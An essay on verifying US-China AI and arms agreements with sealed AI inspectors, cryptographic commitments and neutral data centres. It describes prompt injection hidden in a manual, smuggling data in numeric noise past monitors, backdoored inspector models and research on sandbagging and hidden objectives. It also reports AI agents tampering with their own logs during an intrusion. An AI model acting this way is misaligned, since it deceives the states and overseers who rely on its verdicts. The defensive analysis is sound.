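A language model reads both its instructions and its evidence as text, and it can confuse the two. Chiesa and colleagues mention research in which a specially written email or web page tricked an AI assistant into leaking information. A host could put a sentence in tiny type on page 900 of a maintenance manual, telling the model to report that the factory complied. Restricting the model to a narrow output protects the host's secrets from this kind of attack, but the host could still hide a violation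 by changing a single bit of that output.

The two sides can search the files for such instructions before the model reads them. Misleading evidence that contains no instruction is harder to find. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) tested such evidence on AI verifiers, using 40 pairs of messages from software tools. One message in each pair left out a disclosure that the other included. The verifiers judged whether an assistant's answer followed from the message. In one case a search tool reported 20 documents from 1920, and the verifier wrongly accepted the assistant's claim about how many the archive held. The verifiers reversed most of their judgements when they saw the fuller messages.

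A factory log could mislead in the same way. It may accurately record that forty missiles were shipped but leave out another six waiting in a shed. The remedy is to let the model request missing records, but every request reveals something about what it has found. If the requests go only to the host, the inspecting state learns nothing from them, but a cheating host learns which part of its account looks weak.

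### How often the model is wrong

Shumailov and colleagues asked an early model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, to check whether the points of a network had been coloured in three colours with no two linked points the same colour. The model was right only 35% of the time, and it recognised just 14% of the correct solutions. Much stronger models have since replaced it, so these results are weak evidence of what a sealed inspector could do now. The test is still useful because it found that the model was more likely to write a correct program for checking the colouring than to check it correctly itself. A sealed inspector should therefore use ordinary software to add up missiles, and use the model for questions that need judgement, such as whether two invoices describe the same engine.

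Nobody seems to have published error rates for a current model that judges treaty compliance from a state's files. Research on similar judgements suggests that such a model is likely to give a confident yes or no even when the records are incomplete. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) studied panels of three AI judges that could label a claim as supported, refuted, conflicting or lacking enough evidence. The judges chose the last two labels too rarely, even though the rules allowed them. If an inspector did answer "cannot tell" when it should, a host could keep poor records to avoid being found in violation, so the treaty would have to specify what happens after that answer.

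The two governments could measure the error rates themselves before signing. If the model cleared 149 compliant test cases in a row, they could be 95% confident that it wrongly accused fewer than 2% of compliant hosts. If it caught 29 violations in a row, they could be equally confident that it missed fewer than 10%. Real violations are rare and secret, so the test designers would have to invent realistic ones, as the Americans did with fake warheads in 1967. A clever host would try to cheat in a way the designers hadn't thought of.

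### What a bare "no" proves

Suppose inspectors ask the device "Is the host complying?" 1,000 times, and the host is violating the treaty in 1% of these cases. The device detects 90% of violations and gives a false alarm in 2% of compliant cases, which would be good performance for this kind of judgement. It would answer "no" in 9 of the 10 violations and in about 20 of the 990 compliant cases, so only 31% of its alarms would be correct.

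A "yes" is much more informative, because only one of the 971 clean verdicts would be wrong. The chance of a violation falls from 1% before the inspection to 0.1% after a clean verdict. A sealed inspector with these error rates can therefore provide good reassurance, but its "no" is poor evidence of a violation.

How convincing a government finds a "no" also depends on what it believed beforehand. If hosts violated the treaty in 10% of cases, 83% of the alarms would be true. A suspicious government could reasonably treat the verdict as near-proof, while a friendlier ally thought the same verdict was probably a mistake. The signature would show both of them that the agreed model had produced the answer, but they would have nothing else to examine, whereas in the Krasnoyarsk dispute anyone could look at the photograph.

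Running the same model again on the same files would mostly reproduce the same mistakes. A different model would help more. If its errors were independent of the first model's, it would confirm about 8 of the 9 true alarms and less than one of the 20 false ones, so 95% of the confirmed alarms would be real. But both models may misread the same ambiguous document. If the second model repeated half of the first one's false alarms, only 45% of the confirmed alarms would be real.

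### Sending people in after an alarm

The usual next step is managed access, in which people visit the site but the host can limit what they see, for example by covering equipment unrelated to the complaint. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member request a challenge inspection at any site in another member state to settle questions about possible violations. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that the convention's inspectors can also interview staff. An interview may be the best way to find out about a hidden second set of records, but it also gives a foreign official time with people who know secrets.

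Managed access therefore brings the intrusiveness objection back, though on a smaller scale. In the example above, people would make 29 visits instead of 1,000, but 20 of those would be to hosts that had done nothing wrong. Over time, nearly every host would get a visit. If the device checked a compliant factory every month for ten years, and its errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm there would be 91%.

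A sealed AI inspector could therefore lead to an argument over a quota of visits, as in the test-ban talks. Even a small quota would be useful if cheating was common. If 9 of 29 alarms were real and inspectors picked five at random to visit, they would have an 87% chance of visiting at least one violator. If only one of 21 alarms was real, the chance would be 24%.

The two governments could reduce the number of visits by releasing information in stages. The device might first show only the host which records caused the alarm, so that the host could add missing documents before the model ran again. If this cleared three-quarters of the false alarms and none of the real ones, 64% of the remaining alarms would be real. But a cheating host could use this step to invent an explanation. The device could later show the disputed records to a small panel from both countries, and only unresolved cases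 would lead to a visit.

Governments may not want to wait through those stages. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, sets up a joint technical body but requires it to pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to the United States and China so that each can reach its own judgement. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) instead proposes jointly secured computers for AI data centres, which would take in a lot of information and release little more than a verdict. The draft treaty would make it easier to follow up an alarm, but it would expose far more of the host's secrets.

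A compliant host might also refuse the visit. The device may be most likely to give false alarms at unusual, highly secret sites, where records are incomplete and the host has the most to lose from letting people in. The inspecting state would then have a "no" from the device that was probably wrong, and the host's refusal would look like guilt, as Iraq's obstruction did before the 2003 war.

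## Checking AI data centres in the United States and China

Developers create an AI model in a training run, which uses thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Daley uses a simple agreement about such runs as a test case. The United States and China would each declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computing, and let the other monitor it. A jointly governed technical body would compare the records with lists of chips and ask for managed access if it found a discrepancy. Neither side would have to stop or slow down, but each would get warning of what the other was doing.

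Such warning appeals to both governments only if they expect the race to continue and neither expects a short lead to become permanent. A state that thinks it is about to win permanently would rather keep its rival uninformed. Daley assumes that both want the bargain and asks whether they could verify it.

### What a check would expose

Suppose the agreement covers runs above 10²⁶ operations, and each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second. A data centre with 100,000 chips would reach the threshold in 29 days. To check whether it had, inspectors would want to know how many chips it has, how they are connected, how heavily they are used, what data passes between them and what they are computing.

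The details an inspector would check at a data centre would also interest a spy. The number of chips and how they are connected show how quickly a country could mobilise its computing in a crisis, and where the bottlenecks are. Outages show how reliable its equipment is. The computations run on the chips could reveal a model's design, its training data and the methods of the laboratory that built it. The same chips may also serve military and intelligence programmes, so an inspector could learn which sites matter most in a war.

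Armed forces may not want to reveal where their chips are. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 report by Harack and colleagues for an Oxford research group, suggests sealing military chips inside ordinary shipping containers. Both sides would inspect a container, and the host would then move it to a secret location. Sensors inside would report whether anyone opened it. But a rival could set off an electromagnetic pulse or a small earthquake and work out where the container was from when its sensors reacted. The report calls the idea highly speculative.

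### From chip to verdict

For ordinary data centres, Harack and colleagues mainly propose monitoring hardware that does one narrow job inside each data centre, and a separate data centre, preferably in a neutral country, that both states inspect and guard. Nothing would enter or leave the shared centre unless both states agreed, and each might keep the right to wipe or destroy the shared centre's memory if somebody attacked it.

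Cryptographic commitments connect the two, as in the sealed warhead declarations. Suppose a Chinese company declares a training run and the United States wants to check it. One record could travel as follows:

1. The chips finish a stretch of training and save a copy of the half-trained model.
2. The copy passes through a network device that engineers from both countries have inspected. The device stores the full file for China and calculates its hash.
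3. Both governments receive the hash, which commits China to that version of the file without revealing it.
4. Later, China sends the file to the neutral data centre in encrypted form, along with the data and code for the next stretch of training.
5. Computers there calculate the hash again and confirm that it matches.
6. They repeat that stretch of training and compare the result with the next file China committed to. A match shows that the model came from the declared data and code.
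7. They run American tests on the records, for example to confirm the size of the run. China can inspect the test software, but the United States can keep some of the test content secret.
8. Both governments receive the result, and the centre deletes China's files.

The chips could also produce the hashes themselves. Some Nvidia chips already have the sealed computing features that a sealed AI inspector would use, but Nvidia did not design at least one generation to withstand sophisticated physical attacks. Using both methods would force a cheat to defeat two separate systems.

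The scheme works only for rules that software can check. It also works less well for models that use the internet while running, because they can carry information in and out. A host might hide data in the last digits of numbers, where it would look like harmless noise.

A check after training may also come too late, because a cheat may already have copied the forbidden model. Harack and colleagues propose encrypting the finished model with keys from both states, so that the developer can't use it until the other side releases its key. This would make detection much more useful, but it would also let each government delay its rival's best models by claiming that something looked wrong.

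If the software's result is inconclusive, human assessors could examine the records inside the neutral centre and report one bit per judgement, perhaps by raising a flag that people outside could see. Because the assessors would remember what they saw, the strictest version would have them live in isolation for years afterwards. Harack and colleagues concede that this would be unworkable in most cases.

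### Two other designs

In *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, Cankaya puts the auditing computers inside the host's own data centre, so that not even encrypted secrets have to leave. Cankaya also assumes that neither state will ever trust the other's processors. The same calculation is repeated on at least three sets of computers, one trusted by the host, one by the inspecting state and one by a third party, and nothing leaves the room unless the results match.

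The only parts both sides would have to trust are simple optical ones, which they can inspect. One is a splitter made of fused glass fibres, which gives the host an exact copy of everything the inspecting state's device sends out. A rigged device could still hide a message in the timing or wavelength of its light, so the host's equipment receives each signal and retransmits it. A second splitter lets the inspecting state confirm that the content hasn't changed. One small leak remains, because a rigged computer can deliberately disagree with the others, and the resulting fault conveys one bit of information. The two states would have to agree on how many such faults to tolerate.

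An auditing room might need only three racks of equipment, so guards could watch it closely. But a country with many data centres would need many rooms, and a leak of even a few bits from one of them could matter. A single shared site would be easier to guard, but secrets would have to be moved there. Cankaya does not choose between the two options.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Baker and colleagues, describes six largely independent layers of checks, three technical and three that rely on people. If each layer independently had a 50% chance of catching a violation, together they would catch 98% of violations. In practice, a host that controls the building might defeat several layers at once.

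| Component | What the inspecting state learns | What it can miss | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Hashes or signed records of what the chips ran | Sabotage by the supplier or skilled tampering | Some exist; new ones would take several years to spread, according to Harack and colleagues |
| Network taps | Hashes of the traffic | Data smuggled out by radio or power line | Perhaps several months of focused work for Harack and colleagues; Baker and colleagues still see unsolved problems |
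| Power meters and other sensors | Roughly how much computing took place | Runs small enough to fit within the measurement error | Needs more research, new sensors and trusted computers |
| Neutral data centre | A verdict | Violations the tests don't recognise | A few years of serious effort |
| Auditing room at the host's site | A verdict, perhaps with the hashes of suspicious records | Violations the tests don't recognise | A working draft made largely of existing parts |
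| Interviews and whistleblowers | Whatever staff reveal | Violations by a small, loyal group | Little preparation |
| National intelligence | Possible signs of hidden sites or false records | Hard to predict | Already in use |

Cankaya wants a system that engineers could deploy in weeks or months, but this is a requirement for the design, not a forecast.

The hashes show only what happened to data that passed a monitor. Baker and colleagues point out that inspectors must also account for all the time on known chips and make sure there are no hidden data centres. In 90 days, the data centre with 100,000 chips could perform about 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations. If its declared work accounted for only two-thirds of that, the missing third would be enough for an undeclared run above the threshold. Power meters might reveal a gap that large. But over a year, a 10% error would amount to 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations,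 which is also enough for an undeclared run.

The hashes and meters would not cover a hidden site. A hidden site with 10,000 chips would take 289 days to reach the threshold, so intelligence agencies would have that long to find it. Cankaya leaves hidden sites out of the design and thinks the solutions are more political than technical.

### What engineers have built

Engineers have built some of the parts and run a few small demonstrations. Network taps are already common outside arms control. Deutsche Börse, for example, uses 60 devices in Frankfurt to copy and timestamp its exchange traffic. According to Cankaya, Amodo Design is testing whether optical splitters work at the speeds of AI data centres, and has begun experiments on proving that a computer's memory is empty. Hausenloy and Li used Anthropic's Claude model to build an AI inspector that judged from power, temperature and similar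 readings whether chips were training a model or running a finished one.

Other parts don't exist yet. Researchers at Rice University built a device that removes hidden messages from network traffic, but it used a reprogrammable switch. A treaty would probably need a device with its logic fixed in the hardware, and nobody has made one. Baker and colleagues say more is needed, including research funding, pilot programmes and attempts to break the proposed systems. They expect that hosts could get around the technical layers until this work has made substantial progress.

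Training is also harder to monitor than the use of finished models. A finished model's questions and answers are small files, so a tap can capture them easily, but chips exchange enormous amounts of data during training. Replying to a reader, Cankaya suggested monitoring the use of finished models first, and auditing new models after they are trained until checks on training itself are ready. This would help to show that chips supposedly answering questions were not secretly training a model. But Daley's agreement would monitor declared training runs, and the audits would provide evidence about those only after they had finished.

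Repeating the work exactly may also be hard. Another reader argued that one unpredictable component in the software would spoil the comparison, and that fixing every component would drive serious work onto unmonitored chips. Cankaya answered that common software for running finished models already gives repeatable results. The reader accepted this but still thought training was much harder.

### The case for cryptographic checks

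Harack and colleagues think checks on computing could protect secrets better than human inspectors do. A data centre can erase a computer's memory and prove that it did, and sensors can detect tampering without revealing what the chips are calculating. Computers already use cryptography to verify one another on the internet, so Harack and colleagues also reject the common view that digital things are harder to verify than physical ones.

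Data centres have another advantage over warheads for inspectors, because the evidence is already data. A warhead detector has to turn radiation into data, and the host can interfere at that point, as staff did when they rigged instruments in the 1967 American field test. In a data centre, a tap can record a cryptographic commitment to the data as it passes, before the host knows which records the inspecting state will ask for.

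Software can also check far more records than people can. By Cankaya's figures, if 3,000 randomly chosen records all pass, inspectors can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of all records are false, however many there are. Zero-knowledge proofs could provide similar confidence without showing the records to any of the inspecting state's machines. For a fairly small language model, 100 chips out of a fleet of 200,000 could produce enough proofs in a day to rule out more than 0.028% of the records being false.

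That fleet would handle about 17 billion requests a day, so 0.028% is nearly 5 million requests. But cheating below that limit would be hard to sustain. If only half a million requests a day were false, the chance of catching one would be about 26% on the first day and 95% within ten days.

These figures assume that a check always recognises a violation. A person or an AI inspector must still judge whether an answer served a forbidden purpose, and an AI inspector would raise false alarms. A reader of Cankaya's draft argued that a cheat could hide among these false alarms until the other side learned to ignore alarms. Cankaya suggests testing for common false alarms beforehand and agreeing on how to investigate alarms, but leaves much of the investigation procedure to politicians.

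### Daley's feedback loop

Daley agrees that new technology can verify more while intruding less, but he calls this "only half of the ledger." Better analysis also improves spying, as Vaynman warned about satellites, so the host restricts what it hands over, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Domestic opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand a higher standard of proof. Meeting that standard requires more access, which increases the host's fear of spying again.

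If a legislator asks for ten times more certainty, the host has to accept about ten times more leakage, because inspectors must run more checks. Ruling out a false share of 0.1% takes about 3,000 checks, and ruling out 0.01% takes about 30,000. If one check in 1,000 had a fault that leaked one bit, the stricter standard would raise the expected leak from 3 bits to 30, which is enough to pick out one item from a billion.

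Scientists can measure detection limits and false alarms, but politicians decide how much of the remaining risk to accept, a point Daley takes from Nancy Gallagher's history of the politics of nuclear verification. In the test-ban debates, both sides made technical claims, but the science did not determine how much certainty either side required. Experts knew that a country could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large enough cavity. Opponents of a ban assumed that this would be easy, and treated any chance of it as reason enough to reject the ban. Supporters stressed how hard it would be to dig the cavity and hide the other evidence.

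The hidden site with 10,000 chips could cause the same kind of argument. A supporter of the agreement could say nine months is plenty of time to find it, while an opponent could assume that the chips were twice as fast and the intelligence agencies slow. Better training methods would cause a different problem. If developers could build an equally capable model with half the computing, a run that once had to be declared might fall below the threshold, and the agreement would have to change even if nobody had cheated.

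Demands for access don't always keep growing. In the 1980s the Americans asked for less access as the INF Treaty came closer, partly because they began to imagine Soviet inspectors at their own sites. An AI inspection agreement that applied equally to the United States and China could limit demands in the same way. American companies would probably lobby against any check that gave China a view of their models.

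Daley hopes only to slow the loop. He wants experts from both countries to test the equipment before negotiating positions become fixed. They would agree on assumptions about how a cheat would behave, disclose their funding and have the results independently replicated. Scientists spent two decades developing and testing concepts that later became part of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty's verification system. AI is changing too quickly for that, so Daley suggests short rounds of tests that each country could begin separately.

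### The talks between Washington and Beijing

Trump and Xi agreed to start a government dialogue on AI at their May 2026 summit in Beijing, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. At the White House in September, they agreed to hold the next exchange by November and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Before the September summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said it was important for the two leading AI powers to move "from opaque to more transparency."

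So far this transparency does not include inspections. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) notes that the arrangements have no verification or enforcement mechanisms and describes them as voluntary steps to reduce misunderstanding rather than arms control. According to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, Bessent said after the summit that the talks could cover uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups.

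In a November speech reported in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), Bessent also said he expected the two countries to compare how they test advanced models before release. Of the topics he announced, this is the closest to verification, but it doesn't let either side check the other's models or data centres. Trump and Xi were due to discuss the incident channel in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, thought an AI arms control treaty was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future."

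Talks can raise the fear of spying even without inspections. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials said the renewed dialogue would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Eisenhower's advisers had valued inspections for a similar reason. The technology analyst Paul Triolo says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that the durability of the planned channel for AI incidents will depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

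The incident channel could also create a verification problem. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, Washington might call it an accident, but Beijing would have no way to check. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, says it is unclear how either government would assure the other that it was not under deliberate attack.

Cryptographic commitments might help, and would be much easier to arrange than a neutral data centre. Companies could send the other government hashes of their agents' network traffic in real time, then reveal the traffic from the relevant hour after an incident. The record would have to come from the network, because agents can tamper with their own logs, as OpenAI's reportedly did when they broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. The other government could use the hashes to check that the record hadn't been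 changed later, but not that it was complete or that nobody had secretly ordered the attack.

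## Would a rival trust an inspector built by the leading power?

If the United States built an AI inspector, China would have to judge whether it did anything besides inspect. Other governments have had to make similar judgments about equipment from a more advanced rival, and their suspicions were sometimes correct.

### American intelligence inside UNSCOM

The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) oversaw Iraq's disarmament after the 1991 Gulf War. It borrowed experts and equipment from governments, and the United States used its work for at least one eavesdropping operation, probably two.

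The Clinton administration confirmed the first operation, in which commercial scanners picked up the radio traffic that Iraqi security services used to hide banned weapons from inspectors. UNSCOM's leaders knew about the operation. In a press report reposted by Global Policy Forum, UNSCOM's former chairman, Rolf Ekeus, and a former inspector, Scott Ritter, said the UN had run it. Ritter said his team threw away anything it learned about Saddam Hussein's personal safety, but that American pressure changed the arrangement in March 1998.

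Gellman (1999) described the second operation in the *Washington Post*, citing unnamed officials and documents. UNSCOM's remote cameras watched Iraqi weapons sites, and from March 1996 relay stations sent the pictures to Baghdad by radio. American technicians reportedly hid antennas in the relay stations and put some of the stations near the Iraqi army's microwave links, whose signals are hard to intercept from aircraft and satellites. The antennas picked up ordinary military messages that had little to do with banned weapons. Officials told Gellman they had considered the risk of discrediting arms control, but thought the stakes were high and discovery unlikely.

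The White House and State Department would not comment on the hidden antennas, and UN leaders denied knowing about them, according to Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*. The antennas therefore remain an allegation, though a detailed one. Ritter also claimed that CIA officers on an inspection team might have orchestrated a coup attempt in June 1996, but the evidence for this is weaker. CBS News noted in *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?* that he did not provide proof of all his claims, and a White House spokesman denied that intelligence gathered to support UNSCOM had been used for regime change.

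Ekeus doubted the story about the antennas because Iraqi technicians were always taking the relays apart and should have noticed anything odd. If Gellman was right, the technicians handled the equipment and still didn't notice. UNSCOM's technical staff detected bursts of radio signals when American spy planes flew over, but could not find the source.

Iraq had complained about spying for years. It stopped the inspections after American and British bombing in December 1998, shortly before these reports appeared. The reports therefore didn't end the inspections, but they made it harder to resume them. Russia wanted to abolish UNSCOM, and the Arms Control Association thought the reports might have "fatally undermined" the commission's credibility. In March 1999 a UN panel recommended even more intrusive monitoring, carried out where possible by UN employees instead of experts on loan from governments.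 Inspectors did not return until November 2002.

### Crypto AG

Crypto AG was a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to governments. In 2020 the Swiss parliament's intelligence oversight delegation (GPDel) confirmed that American and West German intelligence had jointly owned the company from 1970. The Germans left in 1993. According to GPDel's report, *Fall Crypto AG*, the company exported both "strong" machines and "weak" ones whose codes the intelligence services could break with reasonable effort. According to DW, CIA officers later called the operation the "intelligence coup of the century."

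Until then, outsiders had suspicions but could not prove them. In 1977 Crypto's former head of research told the Swiss federal police who owned the company and what it was doing to its machines. Swiss military engineers wanted to test a suspect machine, but it took them until 1982 to get one from a neighbouring country. They found a mismatch between the machine's circuits and its manual, but reported a year later that they could neither prove nor rule out tampering.

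Iran jailed a Crypto salesman, Hans Bühler, for nine months on suspicion of spying. He returned home in January 1993, and the Swiss police eventually questioned him and 20 other people connected with the company. Only two of them could describe any tampering. The police traced its ownership as far as a foundation in Liechtenstein and then gave up.

Switzerland's foreign intelligence service had known since autumn 1993 that foreign agencies were behind Crypto, but it told the police it had no sign of this. It also collected details of the weak ciphers so that it could break them too. GPDel believes the Swiss government never received weak machines, partly because it could check or even influence the designs. GPDel concluded that buying encryption from foreign suppliers would be irresponsible.

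### The H20 dispute

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia, the American AI chip company, over "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with American export limits. Washington had lifted a ban on H20 sales about two weeks earlier. The regulator, quoted by TRT World (2025), said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia could track its chips and shut them down remotely. It did not name the experts or offer technical evidence. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors for remote access or control, according to Tang (2025), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops*.

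The regulator also mentioned a real proposal in Congress, the Chip Security Act. Two members had introduced it in May 2025, and it would require advanced chips to have "security mechanisms" to detect smuggling.

By October China had barred its largest technology companies from buying Nvidia's latest chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Senate passes bill that forces AI chipmakers to prioritize sales*. In December Washington approved licences for a more powerful chip, the H200, and in March 2026 Nvidia's chief executive said that the first Chinese orders had arrived (Tom's Hardware's *US Senators call for a halt to Nvidia GPU exports*). China may have allowed these orders because it doubted its own accusation, or because it decided that commercial users needed the computing power enough to take the risk. It would probably be stricter about a device meant to read military secrets.

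Since then, American policy has moved towards part of what the regulator described. A House committee approved the Chip Security Act 42–0 in March 2026, but that version did not require tracking technology or remote shutdown, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). An industry group that includes Nvidia called the bill's requirements untested and potentially unworkable. Bill Foster, one of the sponsors, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could meet the requirements. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account (Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026)).

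On 30 November Nvidia announced that some cloud providers outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which checks the identity and location of chips for American government audits. The software already covers more than 100,000 processors, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Three days later the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to put the Chip Security Act into the annual defence bill. The act, which Congress had not yet passed, would now direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad (Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). Nvidia had already stopped selling H200s to China.

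The act would not let anyone switch off a chip, but Foster plans to propose next year that every advanced processor have to verify a licence before it connects. Whoever issued the licences could presumably withhold them, which comes close to the remote shutdown that China alleged. The act and the proposal give Beijing a reason to expect that later American chips, including any inside an AI inspector, will report to Washington, though they are not evidence that the H20 had a backdoor in 2025.

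### Why a model is harder to vet than a circuit

Engineers can check a simple circuit against its diagram. An American warhead detector has about 500 ordinary parts, each with a known purpose, so an extra part would be suspicious. A trained model has no such diagram, because nobody decides what any one of its billions of numbers should be. Two training runs that start from different random numbers produce different models even if nobody tampers with either, so a mismatch does not imply sabotage.

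Nobody can test all the inputs either. Suppose a backdoor responds to one sequence of ten words from a vocabulary of 50,000. There are about 10⁴⁷ possible sequences, and a computer that tried a billion a second would need about 3 × 10³⁰ years to try them all.

A backdoor could not leak much at once from a sealed inspector that can give only a one-word answer. A rival has more reason to worry that the builder would use the backdoor to cheat at home. If the United States and China installed the same American model in missile factories in both countries, an American factory could trigger the backdoor with an innocent-looking phrase in its records and get a clean verdict no matter how many missiles it made. Because the two devices would be identical, they would appear to China to be applying the same rules.

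### The 2022 proof

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that some backdoors are practically impossible to find and described two ways to build one.

The first method works with any model. The builder adds a check for a digital signature that only the holder of a secret key can produce. If the input contains a valid signature, the model gives the answer the builder wants, and otherwise it behaves normally. Someone who can only ask the model questions would have to forge a signature to find even one input that triggers the backdoor. This assumes secure digital signatures exist, which most cryptographers believe. But someone who could look inside the model might find the signature check.

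The second method hides the backdoor even from someone who has all the model's numbers and its training data. It works on some simple models, including a kind that passes its input through a layer of random numbers and trains only the layer after it. The builder replaces the random numbers with ones that contain a secret pattern, then uses that pattern to change any input slightly and get the answer it wants. Anyone who doesn't know the secret would have to solve a mathematical problem to tell these numbers from truly random ones, and cryptographers believe that problem is too hard for any practical computer.

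The second proof assumes that this problem is hard and that the builder controls the random numbers. It does not cover large language models trained in the usual way. No test can reliably clear every possible model, but a test could still catch the backdoors that people know how to put in a language model.

### Finding hidden behaviour

Results from 2025 and 2026 suggest that access to a model's internal numbers makes hidden aims much easier to find. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal this aim. Four teams then tried to find out what was wrong with the model. The three teams that had its internal numbers and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only exchange messages with the model, failed.

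The UK AI Security Institute's *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) reports a less encouraging result. One team prepared five models, some of which deliberately did badly on certain tests. Another team could not reliably tell which ones were holding back, even with access to the models' internals. A cheating inspector would have to do something similar, deliberately missing violations it could find.

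Microsoft's *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) describes a scanner for language models whose weights are available. Models with backdoors tend to memorise the examples used to train the hidden behaviour, so the scanner extracts fragments of those examples and searches them for the trigger. It caught 36 of 41 models that had learned to give a fixed response to a trigger, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so small a clean sample, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 21%. A rigged inspector might be harder to catch than these models, because its hidden response would be an ordinary "yes."

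### The capability gap

Researchers planted these hidden behaviours using mostly known methods. A government could test its backdoor against every published scanner before handing over the model, and probably against better ones it kept secret. A less advanced rival might then find nothing, as the Iraqi technicians reportedly did with the relays. If the best scanner also came from the leading power, the rival would have to wonder whether the scanner was rigged too.

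However, the rival does not have to match the builder's skill to deter it from planting a backdoor. If being caught would harm the builder nine times as much as a successful backdoor would benefit it, any chance of discovery above 10% means the builder should expect to lose by planting one. The rival can also keep a copy of the model and examine it again years later with better tools, when the builder can no longer change how the backdoor is hidden.

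But whether a builder is deterred depends on how likely it thinks it is to be caught. The American officials in Gellman's account expected nobody to find the antennas. Crypto's former head of research named the company's owners in 1977, but official confirmation took another 43 years, and by then the intelligence services had had most of the benefit.

### Open weights

One remedy is to publish the model's internal numbers, or weights. A weaker state could then draw on researchers worldwide instead of relying only on its own. An older open model may be safer, for the same reason as the 1975 processor in the warhead detector. The two sides could also choose at random among several old models from different countries.

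Publishing the model does not rule out the kind of backdoor in Goldwasser and colleagues' second proof, and it lets a dishonest host practise fooling the inspector. An older model would also make more mistakes.

### Joint training from agreed data

The second kind of backdoor depends on one side choosing the random numbers, so the two states could choose them together. Each picks a number and sends the other a hash of it. Then both reveal their numbers, add them and keep the last few digits. If one picks 417 and the other 905, the sum is 1,322 and they use 322. The result is random as long as one of them chose at random. If their hardware gives repeatable results, both states can then repeat the training separately and confirm that they get the same model.

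Agreeing on the training data is harder. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that about 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and the larger models did not need more. If 250 documents out of 100 million are malicious, a random check of 10,000 has a 2.5% chance of including at least one, and the checker might not recognise it. But the backdoor only made the models produce gibberish, and teaching a model to excuse a treaty violation might take more documents.

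### Two inspectors that must agree

Each state could instead bring its own model. Both models would read the same files in the same sealed room, so neither state would have to trust the other's model.

They would sometimes disagree. In the earlier example, 10 of 1,000 inspected sites were breaking the treaty, and an honest model caught 90% of violations and wrongly accused 2% of compliant sites. If the two models make their mistakes independently, the results would be roughly as follows:

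| Models | Both say "violation" | They disagree | Both say "complying" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 8 or 9 sites, nearly all guilty | 41 sites, 2 of them guilty | 951 sites, almost none guilty |
| Host's model always clears the host | None | 29 sites, 9 of them guilty | 971 sites, 1 of them guilty |
| Inspecting state's model always accuses | 29 sites, 9 of them guilty | 971 sites, 1 of them guilty | None |

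If a disagreement between the two models counts as a pass, a host can rig its own model and never be found guilty, but if it counts as a violation, the inspecting state can accuse anyone. The treaty therefore has to treat disagreement as a reason to investigate. A rigged host model then hides very little, since the nine violations that the other model caught still lead to an investigation. But even two honest models would produce 41 disputes, 39 of them involving innocent hosts. Those hosts would have to explain themselves or let people in.

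Crude rigging would also be easy to notice. A host's model that never reported a violation by the host in 1,000 inspections would look suspicious, but a model that was wrong about a single important site would not. A third model could settle disputes by majority vote, but its vote would decide every disputed case, so both states would have to trust whoever built it.

### The host's own hardware

A host that runs the inspector on its own chips has much less reason to fear a hidden transmitter or a remote shutdown. This arrangement fits GPDel's advice about encryption, and China would probably insist on it after the H20 dispute. But the inspecting state would then worry that the host's chips had altered the verdict.

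Comparing answers from both sides' chips, as in Cankaya's design for data centres, would expose a fault or tampering but would not show which machine was responsible. If the model has a backdoor, both machines will give the same false verdict, so separate hardware has to be combined with one of the remedies for the model.

### A neutral builder

Past treaties give some idea of when states accept outside inspectors. *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026) uses a database compiled at Uppsala University to count 99 verification arrangements in arms control agreements from 1959 to 2015. The parties inspected each other in 58 of the 61 bilateral arrangements and in 53% of the multilateral ones. In the other multilateral arrangements, the inspector was either a body created by the treaty (26%) or an existing outside body (21%).

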